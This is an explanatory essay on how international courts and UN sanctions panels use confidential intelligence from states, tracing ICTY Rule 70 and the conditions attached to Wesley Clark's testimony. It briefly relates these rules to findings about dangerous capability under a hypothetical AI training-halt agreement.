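# Confidential information from states in international tribunals and UN sanctions panels, and its lessons for findings about AI capability

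## Why states give secrets to international bodies, and the terms they set

International courts and United Nations bodies often have to decide questions of fact that a national intelligence service has already answered for itself. For example, a war crimes tribunal may need to know who ordered a massacre, and a government may have a recording of the phone call in which the order was given. The tribunal has no satellites or agents of its own. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *Intelligence cooperation in international operations*, calls the prospect of its getting any remote, since states are wary of authorising a body to spy on them. The government fears that the recording will reveal to its enemies how it intercepts calls, so it either withholds the recording or shares it on condition that nobody else hears it. If it shares the recording on those terms, the judges have to work out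 how they can use evidence that the accused may never see.

The UN was slow to admit that it used intelligence. A 1984 handbook for its peacekeepers called intelligence "a dirty word". *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings* (Ripley, 2025), which draws on interviews with former prosecutors and officials, dates the change to the 1990s, when new war crimes tribunals found that they could not build cases without help from governments. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) describes governments and international bodies using intelligence to justify military strikes, choose targets for financial sanctions and indict war criminals.

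The same difficulty would arise under an agreement with a training-halt trigger, which would oblige the parties to halt some AI training once a model reached a defined dangerous capability. It would arise because the test results would be held by states and companies with military and commercial reasons to hide them. Whoever made the capability finding (the formal conclusion that a model does or does not have that capability) would need rules for using evidence they could not publish and perhaps could not see.

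### What a provider risks

A provider is the state, organisation or person that gives information to an international body in confidence. A state provider usually worries most about protecting its "sources and methods", the agents and technology behind the information. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh explained in LSE's *Intelligence Sharing* (2018) that intelligence involves both a fact the target is hiding and the way the state found it, which that state keeps secret.

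A state faces what Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call a disclosure dilemma only when it would both gain from others learning a fact and lose from everyone learning it. The gain usually comes from incriminating a rival, and the loss comes from others changing their behaviour in ways that hurt the state. In one of their examples, from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs and damaged the inquiry that the publicity should have helped. The release alerted Serbian leaders, who could then go back to the killing fields, destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence.

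In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson describe the damage from disclosure by type of source. After a government publishes an intercepted call, the target changes how it communicates. A published photograph reveals which site is under watch. A human source may face expulsion, prison or death. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration showed the world its pictures of Soviet missiles, to great diplomatic effect, but a CIA memorandum the following March concluded that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Disclosure does not always cause harm, since a target may lack the money to move its facility underground or may already know about the satellite. Cutting out the sensitive parts is not an easy solution, because what remains is often an unsupported assertion by a government that has reasons to lie.

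The United States will sometimes let a suspect go free to keep a technique hidden, according to David Crane, who was a senior lawyer in American defence intelligence before becoming the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone. He told Ripley, "We don't want to let the world know what we can do."

States also restrict documents for reasons that have less to do with security. A document may have come from an ally, whose trust the state would lose by passing it on. Disclosure may also embarrass the state or cost it money. Serbia asked the Yugoslavia tribunal to black out parts of Serbia's records. According to The American Interest's *The Strange Case of Florence Hartmann* (2009), Serbia argued that Bosnia might use the passages in a genocide suit before a different court. The tribunal's published rules allowed such requests only for national security.

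States share secrets mostly because they want the outcome the information would support. In their chapter on the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, Carnegie and Carson find that confidentiality rules led the United States to share a good deal of intelligence when it had a political interest in the prosecution. A promise of secrecy makes it easier for a state to help, but a state that does not want the case to succeed still won't help.

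### What the receiving body risks

The most obvious risk is that the intelligence a state shares is wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, showed the Security Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and most of the other members had no good way of checking it. Chesterman, an international lawyer, told the Carnegie Council (2011) that he began studying intelligence because states were sharing it with international bodies, and that Powell's presentation was the most prominent example.

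States can manipulate international bodies by giving them false information. Ripley cites evidence that American agencies gave the UN's peacekeeping department false figures in 1996 on how many refugees remained in camps in eastern Zaire. More often, a state says nothing false but chooses what to share. Carnegie and Carson compare this to turning a spigot on and off, and point out that no confidentiality system can stop it, so the state that holds the information still influences who comes under scrutiny.

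A state's silence is also hard to interpret. Crane's office repeatedly asked Washington for material on Sierra Leone, without success. Crane blames hostility to international courts and to the indictment of Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia. Stephen Rapp, who later held the same post, told Ripley that the United States had collected very little there. When Rapp was a prosecutor at the Rwanda tribunal, the United States had always answered that it did not have the information. Outsiders can hardly tell a refusal from a lack of information, which matters a great deal for any rule that would let judges hold a state's silence against it.

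Confidentiality can also conflict with the rights of the accused. Secret files may contain exculpatory material, which tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or weaken the prosecution's evidence. A prosecutor who owes the defence this material cannot disclose it and also keep a promise of secrecy to the government that supplied it. This conflict nearly ended the first trial at the International Criminal Court. In the *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) found it understandable that a trial chamber should fear abuse of confidentiality by prosecutors and governments. They also repeated another chamber's view that without guarantees of confidentiality it was "almost impossible to envisage" the tribunal doing its job.

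That second point is why international bodies accept the risks. Brenner-Beck (2025) observes in *The Fire Underneath* that much of the evidence that could prove war crimes touches states' core security interests. Acton (2014) takes a similar view of arms control in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concluding that sharing intelligence endangers both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but that effective verification depends on it.

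### The institutions and their powers

The Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try individuals for crimes committed in the wars that broke up the country, and the tribunal closed at the end of 2017. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member, so the judges could issue binding orders to states. If a state refused to comply, the judges could only report the refusal to the Council.

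The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court that began work in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998). States that have joined must cooperate with the court, subject to an exception for national security. States that have not joined, including the United States, Russia and China, generally have no duty to cooperate unless the UN Security Council imposes one.

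The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, hears disputes between states only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judges may call for a document. If the state refuses, they can take formal note of the refusal but cannot force the state to produce it.

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon operated from 2009 to 2023, mainly to try those accused of the February 2005 Beirut bombing that killed former prime minister Rafiq Hariri and 21 others. Lebanon had a duty to cooperate with the tribunal, but other states could choose whether to help.

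A committee of all fifteen Security Council members runs each set of UN sanctions. Most committees have a panel of experts, sometimes called a group of experts or monitoring team, which is a small independent group that investigates breaches and reports back. Marchi-Uhel (2016) counted ten such panels. The Council urges or tells states to cooperate with a panel, but the panel's members cannot summon witnesses or seize files.

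The Council added an Ombudsperson in 2009 for people and organisations that want to be removed from the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from states and from the petitioner, then sends the committee a report with a recommendation, which the committee may overturn in some circumstances. The committee had never done so by early 2024, according to the United Nations. The United Nations (2024) recorded 102 fully decided cases, 71 of which ended with the petitioner's request granted. The mandate runs to June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and does not include the power to make a state hand over anything.

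### Four outcomes and the proof they need

A criminal conviction can put a person in prison for life, and all the criminal tribunals described here require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The accused also has a right to challenge the evidence. Secret information is therefore hardest to use as evidence in a criminal trial, and prosecutors mostly use it to find other evidence they can show in court.

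A ruling that a state broke the law can lead to an order for reparation, but not to imprisonment. The ICJ has no single standard of proof. Bills reviewed the Court's practice statistically and case by case, and found that the judges require "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations but accept "sufficient" evidence in other disputes. Bills attributes this flexibility largely to the judges' sensitivity to the interests of the states that appear before them. That sensitivity may also affect how the Court responds when a state says a document is too secret to produce.

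A person placed on the UN Security Council's Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions list is immediately subject to an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, measures set out in the Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026). The committee decides by consensus and holds no hearing. The Council asks the proposing state for a detailed statement of its case but has set no standard of proof for the decision. The nearest equivalent is the test later adopted by the Office of the Ombudsperson, which reviews requests for removal from the list. Prost's *The Office of the Ombudsperson; a Case for Fair Process* describes defining fair process for this unusual setting as one of the first problems facing a new Ombudsperson. The office's test is whether there is enough information to give a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, which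 is far below the criminal standard. The usual defence is that sanctions prevent future harm and do not punish past conduct, although a person's bank account may stay frozen for ten years.

A published report is not binding, but it can do real damage because a committee or a bank may act on it. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) contains the thirty-seventh report of the monitoring team for the same list, and such reports come out several times a year across the different sanctions regimes. Panels largely set their own working standards. They look for corroboration, meaning support from a second, independent source, and they normally offer a right of reply, which lets an accused state, company or person see an allegation and answer it.

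### The terms providers set

The most important condition is originator control, which comes from how intelligence services share information with each other. Whoever first produced a piece of information decides who else may see it, even when another state holds a copy. For example, Article 14 of the European Commission's *Working with existing CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET UE/EU SECRET information* requires the holder to get the originator's written consent before declassifying the material, using it for a new purpose or releasing it to another country or an international organisation. The American marking for originator control is ORCON. *ICPG 710.1*, a policy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires anyone who wants to pass ORCON material beyond its first recipients to get the originator's permission in advance.

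Intelligence services also call this the third party rule. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, describes it as a core element of trust between services, and adds that they use it to keep their own overseers from seeing foreign material. Under the rule, a friendly government may hold a document that an international court needs but be unable to hand it over, because the state that supplied it still controls its use.

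Providers also attach narrower conditions. Ripley reports that the State Department's intelligence bureau leads a review of a prosecutor's request by several agencies, and the United States may then share the material in full or with restrictions. In 1993 the United States let the UN commission that preceded the ICTY look at aerial images of a massacre at Brčko, but the commission could not publish, keep or copy them. A more useful arrangement is to share information as lead-only, which means investigators may use it to find other evidence but need the provider's consent to disclose it or use it as proof. The ICTY included a version of this arrangement in Rule 70 of its rules of procedure.

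Judges who need to examine the material themselves can do so in camera, with the public excluded, or ex parte, with only one side present. Hearings are often both, but the accused loses much more from an ex parte hearing than from one that only excludes the public. Judges can try to make up for evidence withheld from a party with a counterbalancing measure, such as a summary, an admission of fact or the exclusion of related evidence. If such measures are not enough, judges may order a stay of proceedings, which halts the case permanently or until the obstacle is gone. If a party refuses to produce evidence it has, they may consider an adverse inference, a conclusion of fact drawn against that party because of its refusal.

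Providers also care about whether the terms will hold. In the 2002 appeal at the ICTY, a government whose name the judges removed from the public version complained that a trial chamber had stripped the protection from one of its officials without first hearing from the government. It argued that governments had cooperated in reliance on "predictable protections", and that the ruling applied even to information they had already supplied. The appeals judges agreed that the trial chamber had misread the rule.

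## ICTY Rule 70 and information given only as a lead

The ICTY's judges wrote the tribunal's rules of procedure and built up Rule 70 in stages. It began in February 1994 as a single paragraph, (A), which lets each side keep its internal notes and memoranda to itself. In October 1994 the judges inserted paragraph (B), on information given only as a lead. In October 1995 they added paragraphs on what happens when a provider later allows that information to be used in court, and in July 1997 they extended the scheme to the defence in what is now paragraph (F). The appeals judges explained in 2002 that everything after (A) exists to encourage states, organisations and individuals to share sensitive information, by guaranteeing that the tribunal will protect the information and its source. They had humanitarian organisations working in the region in mind as well as governments.

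Rule 70 is an exception to wide duties of disclosure. *Prosecution disclosure obligations in the ICTY and ICTR* (Tochilovsky, 2004), a lecture by a serving ICTY prosecutor, listed what the prosecution normally had to give the defence, including the material supporting the indictment, the statements of every witness it meant to call and any exculpatory material. On request, the defence could also inspect other documents that mattered to its preparation.

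### What each paragraph does

Rule 70(B) covers information that the prosecutor received in confidence and has "used solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". The prosecutor may not disclose that information or its source unless the provider consents, and even then must show it to the accused before using it in evidence. So Rule 70 does not let the prosecution put a document before the judges while hiding it from the accused, and the prosecution can use a document that stays secret only as a lead.

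Paragraph (C) applies once the provider has consented and the prosecutor presents the information in court. Under Rule 98 of the ICTY's 1997 rules, judges can ordinarily order either party to produce additional evidence, and can summon witnesses on their own initiative. Paragraph (C) bars them from using these powers to obtain anything further from the same provider. If a government releases one aerial photograph, the judges cannot order the prosecutor to hand over the other forty that came with it, or summon an official of that government to get them. Without this protection, a government that agreed to release one document would risk being forced to disclose the rest of the file.

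Paragraph (D) allows a witness who introduces confidential information to decline, on grounds of confidentiality, to answer any question about the information or its origin. Under the 1997 rules, other witnesses who stubbornly refused to answer a relevant question could face a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison for contempt.

Under paragraph (E), the accused keeps the right to challenge the prosecution's evidence, within the limits set by (C) and (D). Paragraph (F) lets the defence ask for the same protection for specific information it holds, so that a government can help an accused person in confidence too. The prosecutor gets this protection automatically, but the defence needs an order from the judges, which they may grant "in the interests of justice".

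Finally, under paragraph (G), a provider's conditions do not take away the judges' existing power under Rule 89(D) to exclude evidence. They can do so if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove.

### The Milošević appeal

For several years trial chambers disagreed about when these protections applied. In 1997 the judges in the Blaškić case applied paragraph (D) to a witness, let a government representative attend and address them, and limited cross-examination to the subjects the government had approved for the prosecution's questions. In 1999 another chamber doubted that Rule 70 covered a serving diplomat but granted much the same protection. ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Prosecution's Motion to Grant* (2002), a summary of the trial ruling that led to the appeal, records the judges'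 view that the tribunal had "no settled practice".

That ruling came in the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia and Yugoslavia. In May 2002 the prosecution asked to call an official of an unnamed government as a witness. The government's terms were that it would have a representative in the courtroom, the prosecution would keep to an outline of questions the government had agreed to, and cross-examination would go no wider than those questions.

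On 25 July 2002 the trial chamber held that Rule 70 did not cover this witness. It read the phrase "used solely for the purpose of generating new evidence" as a condition on the whole rule, so paragraphs (C) and (D) protected only information that had served as a lead. It was not satisfied that the government had supplied the official for that purpose. In its view the prosecution had received a witness and not "information", could have found the witness anyway, and wanted the testimony only to support evidence it already had.

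The trial chamber then gave the government most of what it wanted, relying instead on a state's right to protect its security interests. It told the prosecution not to ask about confidential matters, limited cross-examination to the subjects covered by the prosecution's questions, and let two government representatives attend.

The prosecution and the government still appealed. The prosecution pointed out that these measures did not include the protection in paragraph (C), so the judges could still demand more material. The government did not object to the measures for this witness, but said that the ruling had made Rule 70 "a dead letter". Milošević filed nothing on the appeal, which left the opposing arguments to the amici curiae, independent lawyers assisting the court.

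On 23 October 2002 the ICTY's appeals judges reversed the decision. They reasoned mainly that paragraphs (C) and (D) apply only after the provider has agreed to let the prosecutor present the information in court. By then the prosecutor is using it as evidence, and so is no longer using it "solely" to find other evidence. The "solely" condition must therefore apply only to paragraph (B). Paragraphs (C) and (D) require only that the provider gave the information in confidence.

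This argument from the rule's wording is not quite as conclusive as the appeals judges made it sound. "Has been used" could refer to the period before the provider consented, and the Blaškić judges had found the condition met for a witness about to testify. The rule's purpose is a stronger argument. A provider needs protection most when its information is about to come out in court, and the trial chamber's reading would have removed that protection at that point from anyone who had offered a witness directly.

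The appeals judges also found that the trial chamber had misread paragraph (B) by asking why the government supplied the information instead of how the prosecutor had used it. They rejected the trial chamber's other reasons too. Testimony counts as information because paragraph (C) explicitly mentions it. A government may still have provided a witness in confidence even if the prosecutor could have found that witness independently, or if the testimony supports evidence already on file.

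### The test left to the judges

The appeals judges also had to decide how far a trial chamber may look into a claim that Rule 70 applies. The prosecution argued that only the prosecutor and the provider could decide whether it applied. The government accepted that judges could check whether the information met the terms of paragraph (B). The appeals judges agreed with the government but limited the check to whether the provider in fact gave the information in confidence.

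Judges can answer that question by looking at the information itself or at a confidentiality marking on a document, by asking the provider to confirm, or by accepting the prosecutor's "mere assertion". If the papers leave room for doubt, the judges should invite evidence from both the prosecutor and the provider before ruling, and let the provider make written submissions.

Under this test, a government does not have to show that the information is sensitive or that disclosure would cause harm. The judges also do not ask whether the information is accurate, although a false lead can misdirect an investigation. The prosecutor's word may be enough, even though the prosecutor is usually the party that wants the protection. The benefit is that a provider can know before handing anything over whether the rule will apply, because that depends on a fact within its control.

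In July 2007 the appeals judges of the Rwanda tribunal, which had a nearly identical rule, gave slightly more weight to the provider's reasons. They considered the rule to be for governments with "a genuine interest in protecting the information", according to *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*, an extract from the case law kept by IRMCT, the body that took over both tribunals' remaining work. They still cited the 2002 decision as the authority on when the protection begins.

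### One document from receipt to trial

Suppose a government gives the ICTY prosecutor a two-page intelligence report stating that an army colonel sent trucks full of prisoners to a quarry one night in July. In the covering letter, the government says it is supplying the report in confidence under Rule 70. The prosecutor may read the report and act on it but may not show it to anyone outside the office, and the defence has no right to know that it exists.

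Investigators go to the quarry and find a mass grave. They trace one of the drivers, who gives a signed statement naming the colonel. The exhumation records and the driver's statement are new evidence that the government does not control, so the prosecutor discloses them to the defence in the usual way. The intelligence report stays confidential, and the colonel's lawyers may never learn why investigators dug there.

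Now suppose the report also says that a different unit was guarding the quarry, which might help the colonel. Under Rule 68(C), as Tochilovsky described it in 2004, the prosecutor had to take reasonable steps to get the government's consent to disclose such material, or at least its existence, but the government could still refuse.

Shortly before trial the driver dies, so the prosecutor asks the government for consent to use the report itself. After some weeks the government agrees, on condition that one of its analysts presents the report in court. The prosecutor discloses the report to the colonel's lawyers, who read the line about the other unit for the first time. If they dispute that Rule 70 applies, the judges can settle the point in a few minutes by looking at the covering letter.

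The analyst explains the report in court. When the defence asks whether the information came from an intercepted call or an informer, the analyst declines to answer, as (D) allows. The judges would like to see the original recording, if there is one, but (C) prevents them from ordering anyone to produce it. The defence may still question the analyst on everything else and call its own witnesses. Afterwards, the judges may decide that a report with no known source proves little, or may exclude it under (G) because the colonel never had a fair chance to test it.

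### The fairness objection

The defence in another case had already attacked the rule itself. Radoslav Brđanin and Momir Talić, a Bosnian Serb politician and a general, were on trial for crimes in the Krajina region of Bosnia, and on 6 May 2002 their trial chamber ruled on the "alleged illegality" of Rule 70. The tribunal's statute gives the accused the right to examine prosecution witnesses, but in the quarry example the most important witness may refuse to say how anyone knows what the report asserts. A government that is not a party to the case also decides which documents the court will see. In July 2002 one of the lawyers assisting the court in Milošević objected to this use of Rule 70 to let a third party "control the admission of evidence in a trial".

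The judges in Brđanin and Talić upheld the rule by comparing it to public interest immunity, a doctrine in some national legal systems that allows the authorities to withhold certain information from a trial. According to the ICTY's summary, they noted that courts have used the doctrine to keep informers safe and make sure informers keep coming forward. Courts also regularly apply it when disclosure to the defence might endanger police or military operations.

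The comparison shows that this kind of secrecy is not unique to international trials, but it leaves out an important difference in who decides. When prosecutors in England claim public interest immunity, a judge decides whether the material may stay secret, whereas under Rule 70(B) the provider decides and the judges may never see the material.

The judges in Brđanin and Talić had also read the rule more narrowly than the appeals judges later did, applying the "solely" condition to paragraphs (C) and (D) as well as (B). The Milošević trial chamber followed them. Within six months, the tribunal had held the rule lawful and then widened its scope.

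When the appeals judges widened Rule 70, they relied on two safeguards for the accused. The first was the trial chamber's power to check that the provider had given the information in confidence, though as the judges defined this check, it can rarely make much difference. The second, the power to exclude evidence under Rule 70(G), has turned out to matter more. In April 2007, in a dispute over proposed testimony by the retired American general Wesley Clark, the appeals judges held that a trial chamber may study a provider's conditions and reject the testimony without hearing it. IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)* records that Rule 70(C) and (D) bind the judges only after they have decided to admit the evidence. The 2007 ruling also repeated a warning from 2006 that states should not treat Rule 70 as a "blanket right to withhold" documents that a trial needs.

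Excluding evidence protects the accused from material the prosecution wants to use, but it does not help a defendant whose best evidence is in a confidential file that the prosecutor does not want to present. In that situation, the tribunal's rules offered little more than the duty to ask the provider for consent, and the ICC later faced the same problem under Article 54(3)(e) of its statute.

### A human rights officer's sources in Sierra Leone

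The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes from that country's civil war, copied Rule 70 with small changes and had to decide whether it protected people other than state officials. Its *Decision on Prosecution Appeal Against Decision on Oral Application for Witness TF1-150* (2006) concerned a UN human rights officer who had worked in the country from 1998 to 2001. The UN waived the officer's immunity on condition that the officer testify in closed session. The prosecution then asked the judges to guarantee that the officer would not have to name confidential informants.

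A majority of the trial chamber refused. It held that the prosecutor did not possess the relevant information, and that the officer could not rely on Rule 70 because the officer had only received it from others. The defence argued that nobody could judge the value of second-hand evidence without questioning the witness about its sources.

The appeals judges reversed the decision in May 2006, following the Milošević ruling closely. They held that the provider is whoever gives the information to the prosecutor, and need not be its original source. Often no single source exists, because a whole community may have pieced the facts together. The judges also rejected the argument that a closed session gave enough protection, because an officer in the field has to promise anonymity during the conversation and cannot make that promise depend on what a court might order years later.

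The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted that testimony from unnamed sources might carry less weight. Its rules had no equivalent of Rule 70(G), so it relied on its Rule 95, under which judges exclude evidence whose admission would bring the administration of justice into "serious disrepute". It held that this rule was broad enough to cover the same cases. But an accused person seems to have more to prove under Rule 95 than under Rule 70(G), since evidence can make a trial unfair without disgracing the court.

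## Testimony by officials on conditions set by their government

A government can redact a document before giving it to a court. It has less control over a live witness, who may answer an unexpected question too fully, so it sets conditions on the questioning. The ICTY later disclosed that the unnamed official in the 2002 dispute over Rule 70 was Wesley Clark, a retired American general. The United States went on to attach conditions to Clark's testimony in three trials. The judges in the Milošević trial accepted them in 2003, but another ICTY trial chamber refused to hear Clark in 2007. In November 2025 he appeared before another court, this time for the defence.

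Prosecutors wanted Clark because he had dealt with Milošević in person. In 1995, as director of strategic plans for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, he served on the delegation led by the diplomat Richard Holbrooke that negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia. From 1997 to 2000 he was NATO's supreme commander in Europe and ran its 1999 bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. IWPR's *Clark Says Milosevic Had Foreknowledge of Srebrenica, Intention to Kill Albanians* described him as the first witness to link Milošević with Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995.

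### The terms in the Milošević trial

After the 2002 appeal ruling, the prosecution needed almost another year to settle terms with Washington. It asked to add Clark to its witness list on 10 October 2003, the day the United States agreed. The judges accepted the late agreement and the importance of Clark's evidence as good cause for adding a witness at that stage. ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for a Witness Pursuant to Rule 70 (B)* (2003), dated 30 October, set these conditions:

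- Both sides had to keep their questions within a written summary of Clark's evidence.
- Milošević and the amici curiae could ask about anything else only if the US government agreed beforehand.
- The court could hear seven paragraphs of the summary in private, and could receive requests to hear more that way.
- The public gallery would stay closed throughout.
- The tribunal would hold back its broadcast for 48 hours, instead of the usual 30 minutes, so that the United States could review the transcript and ask for cuts.
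- Two American representatives could sit in court.

The prosecution had asked for the whole testimony to be heard in a temporary closed session, and for Clark or the American representatives to be able to require secrecy for any passage. The judges instead ordered a formally open session, although the gallery was empty. They allowed the United States only to request secrecy, so they still decided what the public would eventually hear. They gave up much more control over the scope of questioning, because Milošević needed US consent to go beyond the summary.

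The amici had to respond without seeing that summary, because the prosecution had filed it ex parte. They argued that the court should hold closed sessions only for truly confidential material, and that a closed session would unfairly reduce the impact of Milošević's questions. They also thought the procedure might interfere unduly with the trial. They suggested that the United States instead send officials to the courtroom who were authorized to make decisions about its concerns as they arose.

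The judges did not address this suggestion in their decision. They accepted the prosecution's statement that the United States had provided Clark as a witness in confidence. They noted their power under Rule 70(G) to exclude unfair evidence, but did not explain why they saw no need to use it. The ICTY press release *General Wesley Clark to Testify in the Milosevic Trial* (2003) described them as bound by the 2002 appeal ruling, which it said gave the provider a right to impose certain conditions. This overstated the constraint on the judges, because the 2002 ruling had left their power to exclude evidence intact.

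### Two days of questioning

Milošević, who was conducting his own defence, protested before Clark began testifying. He said he knew of no court in the world that had delegated this kind of authority to a government (ICTY 2003, transcript of 15 December). Judge Richard May replied that the tribunal occasionally needed information from governments, and that its rules let them provide it on certain terms.

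Clark then described a meeting in Belgrade on 17 August 1995, about five weeks after the massacre. Milošević had told the Americans that he could get the Bosnian Serbs to agree to a peace deal. During a break, Clark asked him why, if he had so much influence, he had allowed Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, to kill all those people in Srebrenica. According to Clark, Milošević paused and said, "I warned Mladic not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Clark took this to mean that Milošević had known in advance.

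Clark said the only other person in that conversation was the American official Joseph Kruzel, who had since died. But Milošević had been at the meeting and could contest Clark's account without seeing any American files. The next day he called it "a blatant lie", said he had never been alone with Clark and Kruzel, and denied that anyone had discussed Srebrenica.

Milošević also used the prosecution's documents to complain that the scope of questioning had shrunk. The summary attached to the prosecution's application ran to 131 paragraphs, but the witness statement he received just before the hearing had only 45. In the transcript that ICTY (2003) published for 16 December, the prosecutor, Geoffrey Nice, corrects him, since the order allowed questions on anything in the longer document.

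Milošević read out a line from that document, which recorded that Clark "could not indicate any specific grounds" for believing Milošević knew that Srebrenica was a massacre and not a military operation. Clark answered that the accusation of a massacre was all over the news by then, that Milošević spoke good English, and that Milošević's face showed he had understood the question. Nice pointed out that the summary came from notes made with Clark, who had not checked the wording, so the contradiction was less damaging than it looked. Still, the judges had heard Milošević seriously challenge the most important part of the testimony within the limits the American government had set.

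At least some of the narrowing of Clark's testimony came from the judges, who had set aside two days for him, and not from the American government's limits. The prosecution wanted to rely on about 40 of the more than 400 pages in a book by Clark. Nice warned that questions about the rest might breach the order, but he had discussed this with American government lawyers, and the view was that the court could admit the whole book and let Clark answer questions on any of it. The judges hesitated because they doubted that a few relevant pages justified admitting all the others. They also warned the prosecution that if Clark gave evidence on the Kosovo conflict, fairness would require a great deal of cross-examination. Milošević complained the next day that both the war and the book had dropped out of the testimony.

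On the morning of 16 December, Nice put on record that no Rule 70 provider had sought redactions to the previous day's hearing, so the American review left the first day's transcript unchanged. The gaps in the published transcript come from a private session before Clark began testifying, which Nice had requested for procedural points such as disclosure. The tribunal had therefore closed its gallery and delayed its broadcast for a day of evidence that the United States was content to release in full. The precaution may have been necessary to get Clark to The Hague, but the first day suggests the amici were right that officials sitting in the courtroom could have done the same job with the public present.

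### The refusal in the Milutinović trial

Milan Milutinović, a former president of Serbia, stood trial with five others for crimes in Kosovo. In 2003 Clark had testified about dealing with him at the 1995 peace talks in Dayton, Ohio. The Bosnian Serbs crossed out most of a military annex to the agreement. Milošević told Clark to give it to Milutinović, then foreign minister, who returned it with the deleted parts restored.

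On 15 December 2006, after an earlier attempt had failed, the prosecution again asked the ICTY trial chamber for permission to add Clark to its witness list. The chamber ordered the prosecution to clarify the request, received its answers on 29 January 2007, and refused permission on 16 February.

The judges objected to the rule that the defence needed American permission to widen its cross-examination. According to IRMCT's extract from the case, they held that defence lawyers have no obligation to reveal their line of questioning in advance, and that asking for permission on a subject would force them to do so. The appeals judges agreed on 20 April 2007. They reasoned that the defence would have to tell the US government what it wanted to ask about, the government would then have to tell Clark that he could answer, and Clark would therefore arrive prepared.

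Suppose a defence lawyer has found an old interview in which a witness contradicts the testimony he is about to give. The lawyer would normally get the witness to commit to his account before producing the interview. But if the interview falls outside the agreed summary, the lawyer has to mention the subject to the witness's government weeks earlier. The witness then has time to remember the interview and think of an explanation.

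The prosecution argued, reasonably, that the trial chamber should have heard Clark first and then decided whether the conditions had caused any real unfairness. The defence might never have wanted to go beyond the summary, and the discussion of Clark's book in 2003 suggests that the US government could be flexible when asked. The prosecution relied on an earlier appeal in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, in which the judges had considered a restricted cross-examination only after admitting the testimony. But according to IRMCT, the cross-examination in Martić was cut short because the witness died unexpectedly, whereas the American conditions were set out in writing in advance.

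The appeals judges held that a trial chamber does not have to wait for harm, or consider how to repair it, when it can see from the terms that the harm would outweigh the value of the evidence. They were right about this condition, because no later order can restore a cross-examiner's lost surprise. The appeals judges of the Rwanda tribunal took the same approach three months later.

In 2007 the appeals judges found only that the prosecution had not shown an error in the trial chamber's approach, which leaves open whether they would also have upheld a decision to let Clark testify. The order in the Milošević trial had contained much the same condition. The appeals judges also limited their finding to the condition "as it stands", so a government that dropped the requirement for advance permission could try again with the same witness.

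### Clark as a defence witness

Hashim Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo, is one of four former leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) on trial at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague. The KLA was the ethnic Albanian force that fought Serbian rule in 1998 and 1999. The prosecution says the KLA had a well-structured chain of command, which would make its leaders answerable for crimes including more than 100 murders. The defence called Clark to testify that no such chain existed.

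Rule 107 of the court's rules serves much the same purpose as Rule 70 did at the ICTY, and a witness who testifies under it may decline to answer on confidentiality grounds. The Thaçi Defence (2025) informed the judges on 22 October that the US government, as the Rule 107 provider, had cleared Clark's written statement and his testimony. The terms of the clearance limited the topics he could discuss. He testified less than four weeks after the judges were informed.

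Clark told the court that the KLA consisted of local groups with no real command and that Thaçi was its spokesman, according to JusticeInfo's *When Wesley Clark comes to the defence* (2025). Thaçi's lawyer asked whether the KLA could have had a working chain of command without NATO and the United States knowing. Clark said it could not. Similarly, he said NATO would have acted if it had learned that the KLA was organising the violence after the war. "We didn't have that information," he said.

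The prosecutor, Matthew Halling, cross-examined Clark for four hours, working largely from published material. He read from a KLA communiqué about coordinated attacks on 12 police stations in September 1997, and from a history of the KLA that contained a photograph of Thaçi holding a weapon. Clark did not remember seeing anything like the communiqué and had never seen the photograph. He agreed that he did not know whether Thaçi had fought, only that people had told him Thaçi was a political leader. Halling also quoted a 2002 report for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, which described KLA reports as an important source of intelligence for a task force Clark had created. This was hard to reconcile with Clark's account of the KLA as too disorganised to supply much.

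This questioning showed how much Clark did not know about the KLA, but it could not settle whether American intelligence would have noticed a chain of command. To test that claim properly, a prosecutor would need to ask what the United States was collecting on the KLA in 1998 and 1999 and what its analysts had concluded.

The US government had already shown that it might object to such questions. Two US representatives attended when the defence opened its case in September with James Rubin, a former American diplomat. The Kosovo newspaper Koha reported that one of them spoke up when Rubin was asked for details of specific sources and of conclusions reached by people inside the US government, particularly in intelligence. She added that they did not intend to interrupt unless necessary. JusticeInfo's account of Clark's two days of testimony mentions no American intervention, but lawyers may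 avoid subjects they know are closed.

### When judges should refuse the terms

How much a government's conditions limit challenges to testimony depends heavily on the kind of fact the witness describes. Clark described a conversation about Srebrenica that he had heard himself, with Milošević standing in front of him. The American terms did not prevent Milošević from denying the account, attacking its details or reading out the earlier notes.

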